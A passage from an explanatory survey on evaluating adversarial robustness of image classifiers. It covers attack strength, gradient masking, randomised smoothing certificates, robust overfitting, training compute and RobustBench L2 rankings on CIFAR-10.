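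SORA's training perturbations can also exceed the stated radius. The algorithm keeps pixel values valid but does not project the perturbation back into the ball. A random start of up to 8/255 followed by a step of up to 16/255 can change a pixel value by 24/255, three times the test radius. N-FGSM also leaves out the projection. Both methods are usually described as training at 8/255, but comparing them with projected PGD at that radius doesn't hold the size of the training perturbations equal.

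*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* proposes changing the norm instead. Its method measures how concentrated the gradient is in a few pixel values and adjusts the training norm accordingly. A model trained this way has no single training norm, so an L2 test can only partly match its training.

Simpler measures seem unreliable. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), models trained with an L2 penalty (a form of regularisation, unrelated to an L2 limit on the attacker) still lost their robustness late in training. Limiting the size of the weights helped somewhat, but training was unstable and robustness could collapse again at any point.

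### Why the training attack makes a poor test

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points that the attack finds. It can do this by making the model classify images with harmful perturbations correctly, or by changing the model's gradients so that the attack no longer finds those perturbations. A test with the same attack and settings gives a high score in either case.

The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations still exist but following the gradients does not find them. Masking can arise by accident, as in catastrophic overfitting, but some defences do it by design. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) discusses one such defence, k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept,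 so the model's predictions change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby. Taking 1,000 steps instead of 10 does not help much if each step follows such a gradient.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" re-examined 13 published defences, including this one, and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. Nearly all the original papers had already tried attacks designed for their own defence, so the weakness was in how they carried out those attacks.

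Several of the papers combined their defence with adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training by itself. They attribute this to the training attack, because if the added defence stops that attack from finding harmful perturbations, the model never learns to resist them.

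### Two attacks on the same equilibrium network

One way to check for this problem is to train two models with different attacks and test each model with both attacks. Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021) did this on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5 in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*.

An equilibrium network applies one layer repeatedly until its output stops changing, then uses that output to classify the image. PGD is slow on these networks because every attack step requires running the network until it settles, then a second iterative calculation to get the gradient. The researchers' alternative, JIIO, updates the network's state, the gradient and the perturbation together, so that all three settle at the same time. On an MNIST image, 80 iterations of JIIO took 1.4 seconds, while 20 iterations of PGD took 4.4 seconds. The iteration counts are not comparable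 because one iteration of JIIO involves much less computation.

The table gives the accuracy of each model in per cent, with the spread that the paper reports.

| Trained with | Unaltered images | Tested with PGD | Tested with JIIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.47 ± 0.94 | 4.54 ± 1.33 | 4.85 ± 2.93 |
| PGD | 68.48 ± 0.81 | 51.77 ± 0.75 | 50.14 ± 0.74 |
| JIIO | 67.79 ± 2.33 | 51.39 ± 0.56 | 51.25 ± 0.66 |

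The PGD-trained model loses 1.6 points when the test attack changes from PGD to JIIO. The JIIO-trained model scores about the same under both. The ranking therefore depends on the test attack, with the PGD-trained model ahead by 0.4 points under PGD and behind by 1.1 points under JIIO.

These gaps are similar in size to the spreads, so this table alone is weak evidence that the PGD-trained model has adapted to PGD. But the paper repeats the experiment at an L2 radius of 1.0 on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Across the three experiments, five of the six adversarially trained models score 0.5 to 1.6 points higher under the attack used in their training. The exception is the JIIO-trained model in the table.

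An advantage of about one point is small compared with the effect of catastrophic overfitting, but it can reverse a close ranking. The tester can remove it by running both attacks on every model and combining the results, as AutoAttack does with its four attacks.

Gurumurthy and colleagues also note that stopping JIIO early during training would make the model significantly less robust. The network was small and trained for only 20 passes through the data, so its accuracy of about 51% is weak evidence of how equilibrium networks compare with the larger models on public leaderboards.

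### How much further scores fall with more steps

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences, including Pang and colleagues' ensemble, a group of networks that classify each image together. The ensemble's reported accuracy was 48% at an L-infinity radius of 0.01. For most of the defences, a successful attack needed a new loss function or had to target a particular component. For the ensemble, Tramèr and colleagues list only one kind of improvement to the attack, optimising the loss more effectively, which can mean running more steps, restarting more often or choosing a different algorithm.

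Huang and colleagues measured the effect of extra attack steps on 42 image encoders from public collections. An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features, and these had been trained without adversarial examples. The researchers left the encoders unchanged, trained a linear classifier on top of each one to recognise 100 ImageNet classes, and attacked the combined models at an L2 radius of 0.25. Their "budget" is the number of attack steps, not the radius, which stays fixed.

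The score is the share of correctly classified images on which the true class still ranks above the closest competing class after the attack. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 scored 60.1% after 10 attack steps and 8.4% after 200. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 points, but 17 of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points.

The 10-step score did not predict which encoders would lose the most. The rank correlation between that score and the later loss was −0.006, where 0 means no relation. A tester choosing among these encoders by their 10-step PGD scores could easily have picked one of the most fragile.

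A different number from the same 10-step test was a much better guide. The researchers call it drift, and it measures how much more damage PGD does than a single step. Let M be the model's margin on the unaltered image, meaning the score of the true class minus that of its closest rival. Let L be the drop in this margin that the gradient predicts for a perturbation of length ε. In L2, this is ε times the length of the margin's gradient. If one step actually lowers the margin by D₁ and k-step PGD lowers it by Dₖ, the drift is

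$$\rho_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}$$

Suppose two images both have M = 3 and L = 2, and 10-step PGD lowers the margin by 2.4 on each. The model still classifies both correctly, with a margin of 0.6. A single step lowers the margin by 2.0 on the first image, so its drift is 0.2, but by only 1.2 on the second, so its drift is 0.6. On the second image, PGD turned far from its first direction and may not have finished after 10 steps. If 200 steps lower the margin by 3.2, the model misclassifies that image.

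Across the 42 encoders, the rank correlation between the median drift at 10 steps and the later loss was 0.81. A tester with time to run the 200-step attack on only 11 encoders would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones by choosing those with the highest drift, but five by choosing those with the best 10-step scores.

Even 200 steps were not always enough. The researchers also ran 500 steps and examined five encoders closely. Of the images that had survived 200 steps, 28% of those with both high drift and a weak first step failed at 500, compared with none of the 478 with low drift and an effective first step. Ranking the 42 encoders by accuracy lost gave almost the same order whether the longer attack had 200 steps or 500, so 200 steps were enough to find the fragile encoders, but not to score each one exactly.

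### Adversarially trained models need fewer extra steps

The same study included four robust encoders, and none of them lost accuracy when the attack went from 10 to 200 steps, partly because the test was easy for them. A radius of 0.25 is tiny for an ImageNet photograph, and these encoders had much larger margins, relative to the predicted drop L, than ordinary encoders of the same design. The result does not show that 10 steps would be enough at the radius used in their training.

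MadryLab's L2-trained CIFAR-10 models are closer to the matched case. Running PGD for 100 short steps instead of 20 longer ones lowered their accuracy by at most about half a point. For the model trained at a budget of 0.5, switching from PGD to AutoAttack had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by 0.9 points.

A model trained with a weaker attack may lose more accuracy when it is tested with a stronger one. Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA on PathMNIST and report an accuracy of about 45.6% under 10-step PGD and 35.5% under AutoAttack, with the same norm and radius in both tests.

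A sensible procedure is to double the number of steps until the score stops falling, then run a different kind of attack. A flat score shows only that PGD will not find more adversarial examples. If the model masks its gradients, the score may be flat from the beginning.

### Attacks that depend less on their settings

AutoAttack users don't have to choose between step sizes such as 0.05 and 0.125. Its two versions of PGD shorten their steps as they go, so they can cross the ball early and search more finely later. The number of iterations is still fixed in advance.

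Minimum-norm attacks remove the radius from the search. The attack by Carlini and Wagner, as Tramèr and colleagues describe it, looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

$$L(x',y)-\lambda\,\|x'-x\|$$

The first term rewards a wrong prediction and the second penalises the size of the change. If λ is too large, the attack stays too close to the image and fails, and if it is too small, the attack succeeds with a needlessly large perturbation. The attack tries a series of values, raising λ after a success and lowering it after a failure, and returns the smallest perturbation that worked. The tester then checks whether that perturbation's length is at most 0.5. The attack needs no projection and no step size suited to a particular ball, but it does need enough iterations to converge.

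Neither approach is a complete answer. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic attack can replace one designed for the defence, because no single strategy worked on all 13 defences. Some of the original attacks had maximised a loss that did not reliably indicate misclassification, and such an attack can fail even if it finds the maximum. For adversarially trained models without unusual components, the standard attacks seem to leave little room for improvement, since even the strongest combination in *Adversarial Frontiers* gave nearly the same results as AutoAttack on the L2-trained models.

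### Models with random components

Some defences use randomness each time they classify an image, for example by adding noise to it. The gradient then varies between calculations even for the same image, so if an attack uses only one gradient per step, the randomness affects the direction of each step.

The standard solution is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws:

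$$\bar g=\frac{g_1+g_2+\cdots+g_n}{n}$$

Here n is the number of draws, and each g is the gradient calculated with one draw. Suppose the gradient for one pixel value is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in the other 40%. A single draw gives the wrong sign 40% of the time. An average over five draws gives the wrong sign 32% of the time, and an average over 20 gives it 13% of the time, with an exact tie in another 12%. Too few draws therefore weaken the attack much as too few steps do.

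Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) use both settings in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* to test a network of artificial oscillators that start in a random state. At an L2 budget of 0.5, they run PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, using five restarts and five draws per gradient. The 100-step version needs 2,500 gradients per image. Their main test is AutoAttack's version for random models, with 20 draws per gradient.

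Habibi and colleagues report an accuracy of 76.6% in that main test, at L-infinity 8/255 on CIFAR-10, for a model that never saw an adversarial example in training. Ordinary training usually gives almost no robustness, so this result needs particular care. They also tried attacks without gradients and adversarial examples made on a different network, and they caution that their score is not directly comparable with those of non-random models on RobustBench. Another check for such a model is to fix its starting state, which makes it deterministic and removes the need for averaging.

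The tester also has to decide what counts as a correct answer, since a randomized model may classify the same altered image correctly one time and wrongly the next. A paper should state how many times the model classified each image and how the final score combines the results.

### Proving a lower limit

An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, however many steps it takes. Randomised smoothing (Cohen et al., 2019) gives a lower bound in L2 without using an attack.

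The method turns an ordinary classifier into a new, smoothed one. To classify an image, it adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the pixel values many times and takes the class that the original classifier predicts most often. As *RRISE* (2026) sets out, if that class has a probability p of more than one half under the noise, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

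can change the smoothed classifier's prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so it is 0 when p is 50%, 1 when p is about 84% and 2 when p is about 98%.

Certified accuracy at L2 0.5 is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius R of at least 0.5. The probability needed to reach that radius depends on the noise.

| Noise σ | Typical L2 length of the noise on CIFAR-10 | Probability needed for R = 0.5 |
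|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13.9 | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 27.7 | 84.1% |
| 1.0 | 55.4 | 69.1% |

More noise lowers the probability needed for the certificate, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. Even at σ = 0.25, the noise is about 28 times as long as the perturbation the certificate covers.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from samples and uses a cautious lower bound. Using too few samples therefore underestimates robustness, whereas using too few attack steps overestimates it. At 99.9% confidence, if the classifier correctly labels all 100 of 100 noisy copies of an image, the lower bound on p is only 93.3%. At σ = 0.25 that gives a radius of 0.375, so no image could be certified at 0.5. Certifying an image at 0.5 takes about 300 copies, all classified correctly.

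Too few attack steps make a model look more robust than it is, while too few noise samples make it look less robust. Because the certificate is statistical, up to about 10 in 10,000 images could still receive a radius that is too large at 99.9% confidence per image.

Large radii and precise estimates need many samples. *RRISE* gives the example of certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 samples each, which took more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. It proposes training a second network to predict the class probabilities under noise directly. A one-time calibration step then makes the predicted radii valid with high probability.

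A certified accuracy applies to the smoothed classifier, and the original classifier may have no robustness at all. To compare the certified accuracy fairly with a PGD score, the tester has to attack the smoothed classifier, averaging its gradients over the noise. The smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy then lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, apart from sampling error.

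## How does the length of training change which method looks best?

A method can lead after 50 passes through the training data and trail after 200, so which method looks best can depend on when each developer stops training. Clean accuracy usually keeps rising during adversarial training, but on a small dataset robust accuracy tends to peak partway through and then fall, and methods peak at different times. One weight update can also take several times as much computation in one method as in another.

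### Clean and robust accuracy over time

A learning curve plots accuracy against the amount of training, often measured in epochs, or passes through the training images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 models for 200 epochs in batches of 128. The learning rate, which scales each weight change, started at 0.1 and dropped to 0.01 at epoch 100 and 0.001 at epoch 150.

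In an L-infinity run at 8/255, robust accuracy on the test images jumped to 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Over the same period, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, and clean test accuracy rose by half a percentage point.

Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. It shows up only on new images, and the attack used in training is enough to reveal it. It differs from the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, which a stronger attack can reveal even on the training images.

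Comparing methods at a single point in training can favour the one that learns faster. Suppose method A reaches 66% robust accuracy after 30 epochs and peaks at 68%, while method B reaches 60% after 30 epochs and peaks at 71% after 110. A researcher who stops both at 30 epochs will report a six-point lead for A, although B produces the better model when trained for longer. At 200 epochs, the comparison also depends on how much each method has overfitted since its peak.

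### How large is the fall in L2?

The table shows Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for three training methods, all with a variant of ResNet-18 and an L2 radius of 128/255. The best checkpoint is the saved copy of the model with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. The figures for the end of training are averages over the last five epochs.

| Training method | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Clean accuracy, end |
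|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| One step | 70.8% | 68.4% | 89.5% | 90.1% |
| TRADES | 46.4% | 41.8% | 84.3% | 66.1% |

The PGD model lost 2.7 points of robust accuracy after its peak and gained 0.3 points of clean accuracy. A developer who chose between these two checkpoints by clean accuracy would pick the less robust one.

PGD training beats one-step training by 0.8 points if both use their best checkpoint and by 0.5 points if both run to the end. But the best one-step checkpoint beats the final PGD model by 1.9 points. Comparing the best checkpoint of a new method with the final checkpoint of a baseline could therefore show a gain even if the new method is weaker.

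TRADES trains on the sum of two terms. One is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image, and the other is the largest change an attack can cause in the model's predicted probabilities, multiplied by a constant β. Its low scores in the table are weak evidence against it. The TRADES code did not include L2 settings for CIFAR-10, so Rice and colleagues reused their PGD settings of 10 steps of 15/255. Later work with other settings, larger networks and more images has reached about 80% and above with TRADES at the same radius.

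The fall after the peak varies between datasets. CIFAR-100 showed a fall of 5.7 points in L2 and 6.7 in L-infinity, and the L2 model's clean accuracy also fell. SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, showed a fall of 1.2 points in L2 and 6.6 in L-infinity, and the L2 model was already declining after the ninth epoch.

Robust accuracy fell most on ImageNet, where Rice and colleagues continued training MadryLab's L2 model. It dropped from a best of 37.0% to 5.2%. The size of the attack is unclear, because the paper gives the L2 radius as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places.

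### Early stopping and the lead of newer methods

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that did best on held-out images and discarding any later training. Rice and colleagues argue that it can match the gains of virtually all then-recent methods for improving PGD training.

Their main evidence is a comparison with TRADES, then among the strongest methods, on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity perturbation budget of 8/255. Both methods used a Wide ResNet, a larger network than ResNet-18.

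| Training method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

TRADES is slightly ahead at the end of training, but PGD is ahead by 1.8 points if both stop at their best checkpoints. If only TRADES stops early, it leads by 6.4 points. The published TRADES result came from an early checkpoint, so comparing it with a fully trained PGD model made a gain from stopping early look like a gain from TRADES.

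This is strong evidence that the lead over PGD that the TRADES paper reported in L-infinity depended on when training stopped. It is weaker evidence about L2, because the L2 run of TRADES used borrowed settings and because PGD lost only a third as much robust accuracy after its peak in the L2 run as in the L-infinity run, so early stopping had less to recover.

In both tables, the best checkpoint is the one that scored highest on the test images, which gives every method a small unfair advantage. To measure this advantage, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to choose the checkpoint for a ResNet-18 in L-infinity. That checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the highest-scoring checkpoint, so the advantage was only 0.2 percentage points, at least in that run.

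The experiments also tested whether other remedies could replace early stopping. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, ended at 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images, ended at 50.9%, both below the 53.1% from early stopping. Wider networks scored higher but still declined after their peak.

Adding 500,000 images labeled by another classifier worked better. The best checkpoint reached 59.8% robust accuracy, but accuracy varied by almost ten points between late checkpoints and averaged 52.9% at the end. Each epoch took twice as much computation because half of every batch came from the added images.

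The learning-rate schedule matters too. Four smoother schedules all led to robust overfitting, and each had a lower peak than the schedule with sudden cuts. Making the first cut at epoch 60 instead of 100 lowered the peak by only 0.7 points.

A short schedule can also replace early stopping. With L-infinity perturbations, a one-step method with a learning rate that rose and then fell over 50 epochs finished at 46.8%, compared with 46.3% for the best checkpoint from 200 epochs with the usual schedule. The developer still has to choose the length well, because too few epochs leave the model undertrained and too many bring back the overfitting.

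### With enough data, longer training helps

Researchers still disagree about the cause of robust overfitting. A common view is that 50,000 images are too few for a model to learn robustness that carries over to new images. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for this view in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. They generated up to 50 million new images with an existing diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had been trained only on CIFAR-10 images. They then trained classifiers with TRADES on a mixture of real and generated images.

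An epoch here means 50,000 images, however many are available. In the run with 20 million generated images, one fifth of each batch was real. Over 2,400 epochs, the model therefore saw each real image about 480 times and each generated image about five times, so it had much less opportunity to memorise the generated ones.

The table gives AutoAttack results at L-infinity 8/255 for a Wide ResNet trained in batches of 2,048. "Early" means the checkpoint that did best on 1,024 held-out images.

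| Epochs | No generated images, early | No generated images, end | 20 million, early | 20 million, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 54.6% | 44.9% | 63.7% | 63.8% |
| 800 | 53.1% | 44.6% | 65.7% | 65.6% |
| 1,200 | – | – | 66.3% | 66.6% |
| 1,600 | – | – | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 2,400 | – | – | 67.3% | 67.3% |

Without generated images, the best checkpoint came before epoch 90 and longer training didn't help. With them, the best checkpoint came near the end of every run, and each longer run scored higher, though the gains became small after 1,600 epochs.

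The stopping rule also changes how much the extra images appear to help. At 400 epochs, they add 9 points if both models stop early and 19 points if both run to the end. The 19-point gain includes the effect of overfitting in the model trained without extra images.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while keeping the training length at 400 epochs and the batch size at 512.

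| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The peak comes later as the number of images grows, and with 500,000 or more images there is no real fall after it. Stopping every run at epoch 100 would suit the model trained without generated images but would end most of the other runs long before their peak.

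These experiments on length and data used L-infinity. At an L2 radius of 128/255, Wang and colleagues report only finished models.

| Network | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 93.8% | 80.0% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 95.2% | 83.6% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 94.5% | 81.2% |
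| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 95.5% | 84.9% |

Each network gains about 3.7 points between its two rows, but the number of images, the batch size and the number of epochs all change together. No L2 experiment in the paper separates the effect of training length from that of the number of images. The L-infinity results suggest that length accounts for much of the gain: going from 1 million to 50 million images at a fixed length added 1.2 points, while going from 400 to 2,400 epochs with 20 million images added 3.6.

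Better images can also outweigh longer training. An earlier L2 model with the larger network trained for 800 epochs with 1 million images from an older generator. It scored 80.4%, 0.8 points lower than the 400-epoch model in the table.

### Training length and attacks outside the training set

More training can make a model more robust to most attacks but less robust to a few. Dai and colleagues tracked models trained against perturbations limited by a learned measure of visual similarity and averaged the results over three runs. As training continued, the models' average competitiveness ratio over many attacks generally rose, but their lowest ratio on any attack fell.

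With more training, the lowest ratio fell for elastic deformations but rose for every other type of attack. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best average would therefore train for longer than one who chose the checkpoint with the best worst case. An L2-trained model may behave differently, since its training attack allows other changes to the image.

Stopping rules also affect the competitiveness ratio through its reference models. Dai and colleagues trained each reference ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and kept the version from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test images. Using the version from the end of training instead would probably make the reference weaker on some attacks, which would make every other model's ratio on those attacks look better.

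### Why adversarial training can be faster in a linear model

In a simple case with a linear classifier, a formula gives the effect of training length. Suppose the training set has two examples, (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and the classifier's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The largest-margin classifier is the most robust in L2. It has w₂ = 0, which puts its boundary at a distance of 1 from both examples.

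Let training start from the weights (0, 1), which use only the second value, and let the loss be e to the power of minus the score times the label. For both examples, the clean loss is then

$$L_{\text{clean}}=e^{-w_1}$$

Gradient descent raises w₁ and never changes w₂. The updates shrink as the loss shrinks, so w₁ grows roughly like ln(1 + t), where t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. The angle between the weights and the best direction therefore shrinks roughly like 1/ln t, so halving a small angle requires roughly squaring t.

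An L2 attacker with a radius of 0.5 lowers each example's score in favour of the right label by 0.5 times the length of w, so the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{adv}}=e^{-w_1+0.5\|w\|_2}$$

Training against this attacker raises w₁ and shrinks w₂, because a useless weight now adds to the loss. The angle eventually shrinks like 1/(ln t)². For a general radius ε below 1, the exponent on ln t is 1/(1 − ε) instead of 2, so training approaches the best direction faster as the radius nears the margin. Above a radius of 1, the attacker can fool any linear classifier on these examples, and the best weights are zero.

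The table gives the approximate number of updates needed to reach several angles at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Angle from the best direction | Distance from examples to boundary | Clean training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.50 | 80 | 40 |
| 12° | 0.98 | 11,000 | 340 |
| 6° | 0.995 | 1.4 million | 670 |
| 3° | 0.999 | 19 billion | 1,350 |

Clean accuracy doesn't show this difference, because it is 100% after the first update in both cases. Robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5 shows it only briefly. After 50 updates, it is 100% with adversarial training and 0% with clean training, but by 100 updates it is 100% with both.

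Deep networks may not follow these rates. The calculation assumes that a classifier can separate the examples with a margin larger than the radius, the attack is exact, and the input features stay fixed. In a deep network, the attack is approximate and the features change as the weights change. The calculation also covers only the training examples. More training always helps in this linear case, but in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy on the test images fell while the fit to the training images kept improving.

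The choice of norm can also affect training speed. Xing and colleagues analyse linear regression and two-layer networks with squared loss, and find that training against L-infinity attacks generally needs a lower learning rate and more updates than training against L2 attacks. If this holds for image classifiers, comparing the two norms after the same number of updates could favour L2.

The smoothed L2 attack, which shortens the perturbation when the gradient is small, can require long training. In the theorem for linear regression, the learning rate is proportional to the smoothing constant ξ and the number of updates is inversely proportional to it, so a tenth of the smoothing requires ten times as many updates. On CIFAR-10, the comparison between the smoothed and ordinary attacks used 100 epochs, then 200 in case the model trained with the ordinary attack hadn't finished learning. The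 smoothed attack still did better with 200 epochs.

### What an update costs

With batches of 128, 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 take 78,200 updates. A gradient pass runs the batch forward through the network and then back. Ten-step PGD training takes ten gradient passes per update for the attack and one for the weights, or 860,200 in total. A one-step method takes two per update, or 156,400 in total. PGD training therefore takes 5.5 times as much computation for the same number of updates. TRADES takes slightly more computation than plain PGD because it also processes the unaltered images.

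A pass over a batch of 2,048 images takes 16 times as much computation as a pass over 128, so counts of updates or passes are comparable only at the same batch size. Counting image gradients avoids this problem, where one image gradient is one gradient pass for one image.

| Training run on CIFAR-10 | Batch size | Epochs | Updates | Attack steps | Image gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training in the robust overfitting study | 128 | 200 | 78,200 | 10 | 110 million |
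| L2 reference model for the competitiveness ratio | 256 | 100 | 19,600 | 20 | 105 million |
| Longest run with 20 million generated images | 2,048 | 2,400 | 60,000 | 10 | 1.3 billion |

The reference model uses a quarter as many updates as the PGD model but nearly as much compute, because its batches are twice as large and its attack takes twice as many steps. The run with generated images uses fewer updates than the PGD model but 12 times as much compute for a network of the same size.

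The smaller of the two L2 networks trained by Wang and colleagues is an even clearer case. Its 1,600-epoch run processes four times as many images as its 400-epoch run but takes almost the same number of updates (40,000 versus 39,200), because the batches in the longer run are four times as large.

In the L-infinity experiments with 5 million generated images, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 at 400 epochs raised AutoAttack accuracy from 63.9% to 65.5%, even though it cut the number of updates from 156,400 to 10,000. The number of updates is therefore a poor measure of the amount of training when the batch size varies.

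Gradient counts also leave out some work, such as generating training images. Wang and colleagues needed about 3.45 minutes per epoch to train the smaller network on four A100 processors, so 2,400 epochs take about 138 hours. They generated 5 million images in about 11 hours on the same hardware. At that rate, generating 20 million images adds about 44 hours to the training time, though other projects can reuse the images.

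Earlier training also counts toward a method's training length. Croce and Hein's three-epoch L2 fine-tuning takes little compute only if we leave out the L-infinity training the model had already received.

Choosing a checkpoint adds less computation. Running a ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch takes 10,000 image gradients per epoch. That adds about 2% to ten-step PGD training, which takes 550,000 gradients per epoch, and 10% to one-step training, which takes 100,000.

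### Three ways to match the training

Depending on the purpose of the comparison, researchers can train two methods for the same number of updates, train them for the same number of gradient passes, or stop each one at its own best point.

If every method is trained for the same number of updates, the batch size and learning-rate schedule can also stay the same, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of a new loss or attack. But this comparison doesn't account for the compute each update takes, so it favours methods with long attacks.

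Comparing the methods at equal gradient passes suits a developer with limited computing time, but the result depends on how much time is available. With 860,200 passes each, PGD gets 200 epochs and the one-step method gets 1,100, while with 156,400 passes each, PGD gets only 36 and the one-step method gets 200. Each run also needs a learning-rate schedule that fits its length. Stopping PGD at epoch 36 of a 200-epoch schedule would end training long before the first cut in the learning rate, when robust accuracy is still well below its peak.

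If each method stops training when its robust accuracy on held-out images peaks, neither loses because of robust overfitting or a badly timed stop. This rule is the most useful for finding the most robust model, but it can obscure a large difference in training compute. Both methods also need the same maximum training length and the same validation attack, which should take several steps so that it can detect catastrophic overfitting.

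The following figures are invented. They describe a ten-step method and a one-step method, both trained with batches of 128 and a schedule adjusted to the length of each run.

| Rule | Ten-step method | One-step method | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal updates (78,200 each) | 68% at epoch 200 | 69% at epoch 200 | One-step |
| Equal passes (860,200 each) | 68% at epoch 200 | 65% at epoch 1,100 | Ten-step |
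| Equal passes (about 156,400 each) | 63% at epoch 36 | 69% at epoch 200 | One-step |
| Own validated best within 200 epochs | 71% at epoch 105 | 70% at epoch 102 | Ten-step |

In this example, the ten-step method has the higher peak but overfits faster, so it scores lower at epoch 200. With a large budget of gradient passes, the one-step method trains for so long that it overfits and falls behind. With a small budget, the ten-step method runs out of passes before it has learned enough. With early stopping in the large-budget comparison, the researcher could keep the one-step method's 70% checkpoint. The ten-step method would still win, but by one point instead of three.

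## How should two methods be compared at the same budget, and what do published rankings show?

Two methods should differ only in the part under test. They should share the norm, radius, network, training images, stopping rule and attack, and the researcher should train with each method several times. Published rankings fix only the norm, the radius and most of the attack, so they can show which trained model is the most robust, but rarely which part of its training made it so.

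### The ranking at L2 0.5

An early edition of RobustBench, from about the end of 2020, lists eight robust CIFAR-10 models. MMA (66.09%) and DDN (66.44%) are at the bottom, and MadryLab's ResNet-50 is fifth with 69.24%. The two best models, both by Gowal and colleagues, scored 74.50% without extra training images and 80.53% with them.

The list had grown to 20 models by May 2026, according to Croce and colleagues' published data. Most of the additions come from Rebuffi, Augustin, Sehwag, Rade, Wang and their colleagues. Another addition, MeanSparse, modifies a model after training. Wu and colleagues, whose model was already on the early list, perturb the weights as well as the images during training.

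In the table, WRN stands for Wide ResNet, and the two numbers after it are the network's depth and width. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any attack the organisers accept, usually AutoAttack.

| Rank | Model | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | On the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | No |
| 2 | MeanSparse | WRN-70-16 | 95.51% | 84.33% | No |
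| 3 | Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 95.16% | 83.68% | No |
| 4 | Rebuffi and colleagues, extra photographs | WRN-70-16 | 95.74% | 82.32% | No |
| 5 | Gowal and colleagues, extra photographs | WRN-70-16 | 94.74% | 80.53% | Yes |
| 6 | Rebuffi and colleagues, generated images | WRN-70-16 | 92.41% | 80.42% | No |
| 7 | Rebuffi and colleagues, generated images | WRN-28-10 | 91.79% | 78.80% | No |
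| 8 | Augustin and colleagues, "extra" version | WRN-34-10 | 93.96% | 78.79% | No |
| 9 | Sehwag and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 90.93% | 77.24% | No |
| 10 | Augustin and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 92.23% | 76.25% | No |
| 11 | Rade and colleagues, generated images | ResNet-18 variant | 90.57% | 76.15% | No |
| 12 | Rebuffi and colleagues, generated images | ResNet-18 variant | 90.33% | 75.86% | No |
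| 13 | Gowal and colleagues, no extra images | WRN-70-16 | 90.90% | 74.50% | Yes |
| 14 | Sehwag and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 89.76% | 74.41% | No |
| 15 | Wu and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 88.51% | 73.66% | Yes |
| 16 | Augustin and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 91.08% | 72.91% | Yes |
| 17 | MadryLab | ResNet-50 | 90.83% | 69.24% | Yes |
| 18 | Rice and colleagues | ResNet-18 variant | 88.67% | 67.68% | Yes |
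| 19 | DDN | WRN-28-10 | 89.05% | 66.44% | Yes |
| 20 | MMA | WRN-28-4 | 88.02% | 66.09% | Yes |

The newest entry is MeanSparse, from June 2024. Bunzel (2026) also notes in *VanillaBench* that no model on RobustBench is newer than 2024. The top of the list therefore shows what developers have submitted, which may lag behind what they can now achieve.

### Which part of the recipe made the difference?

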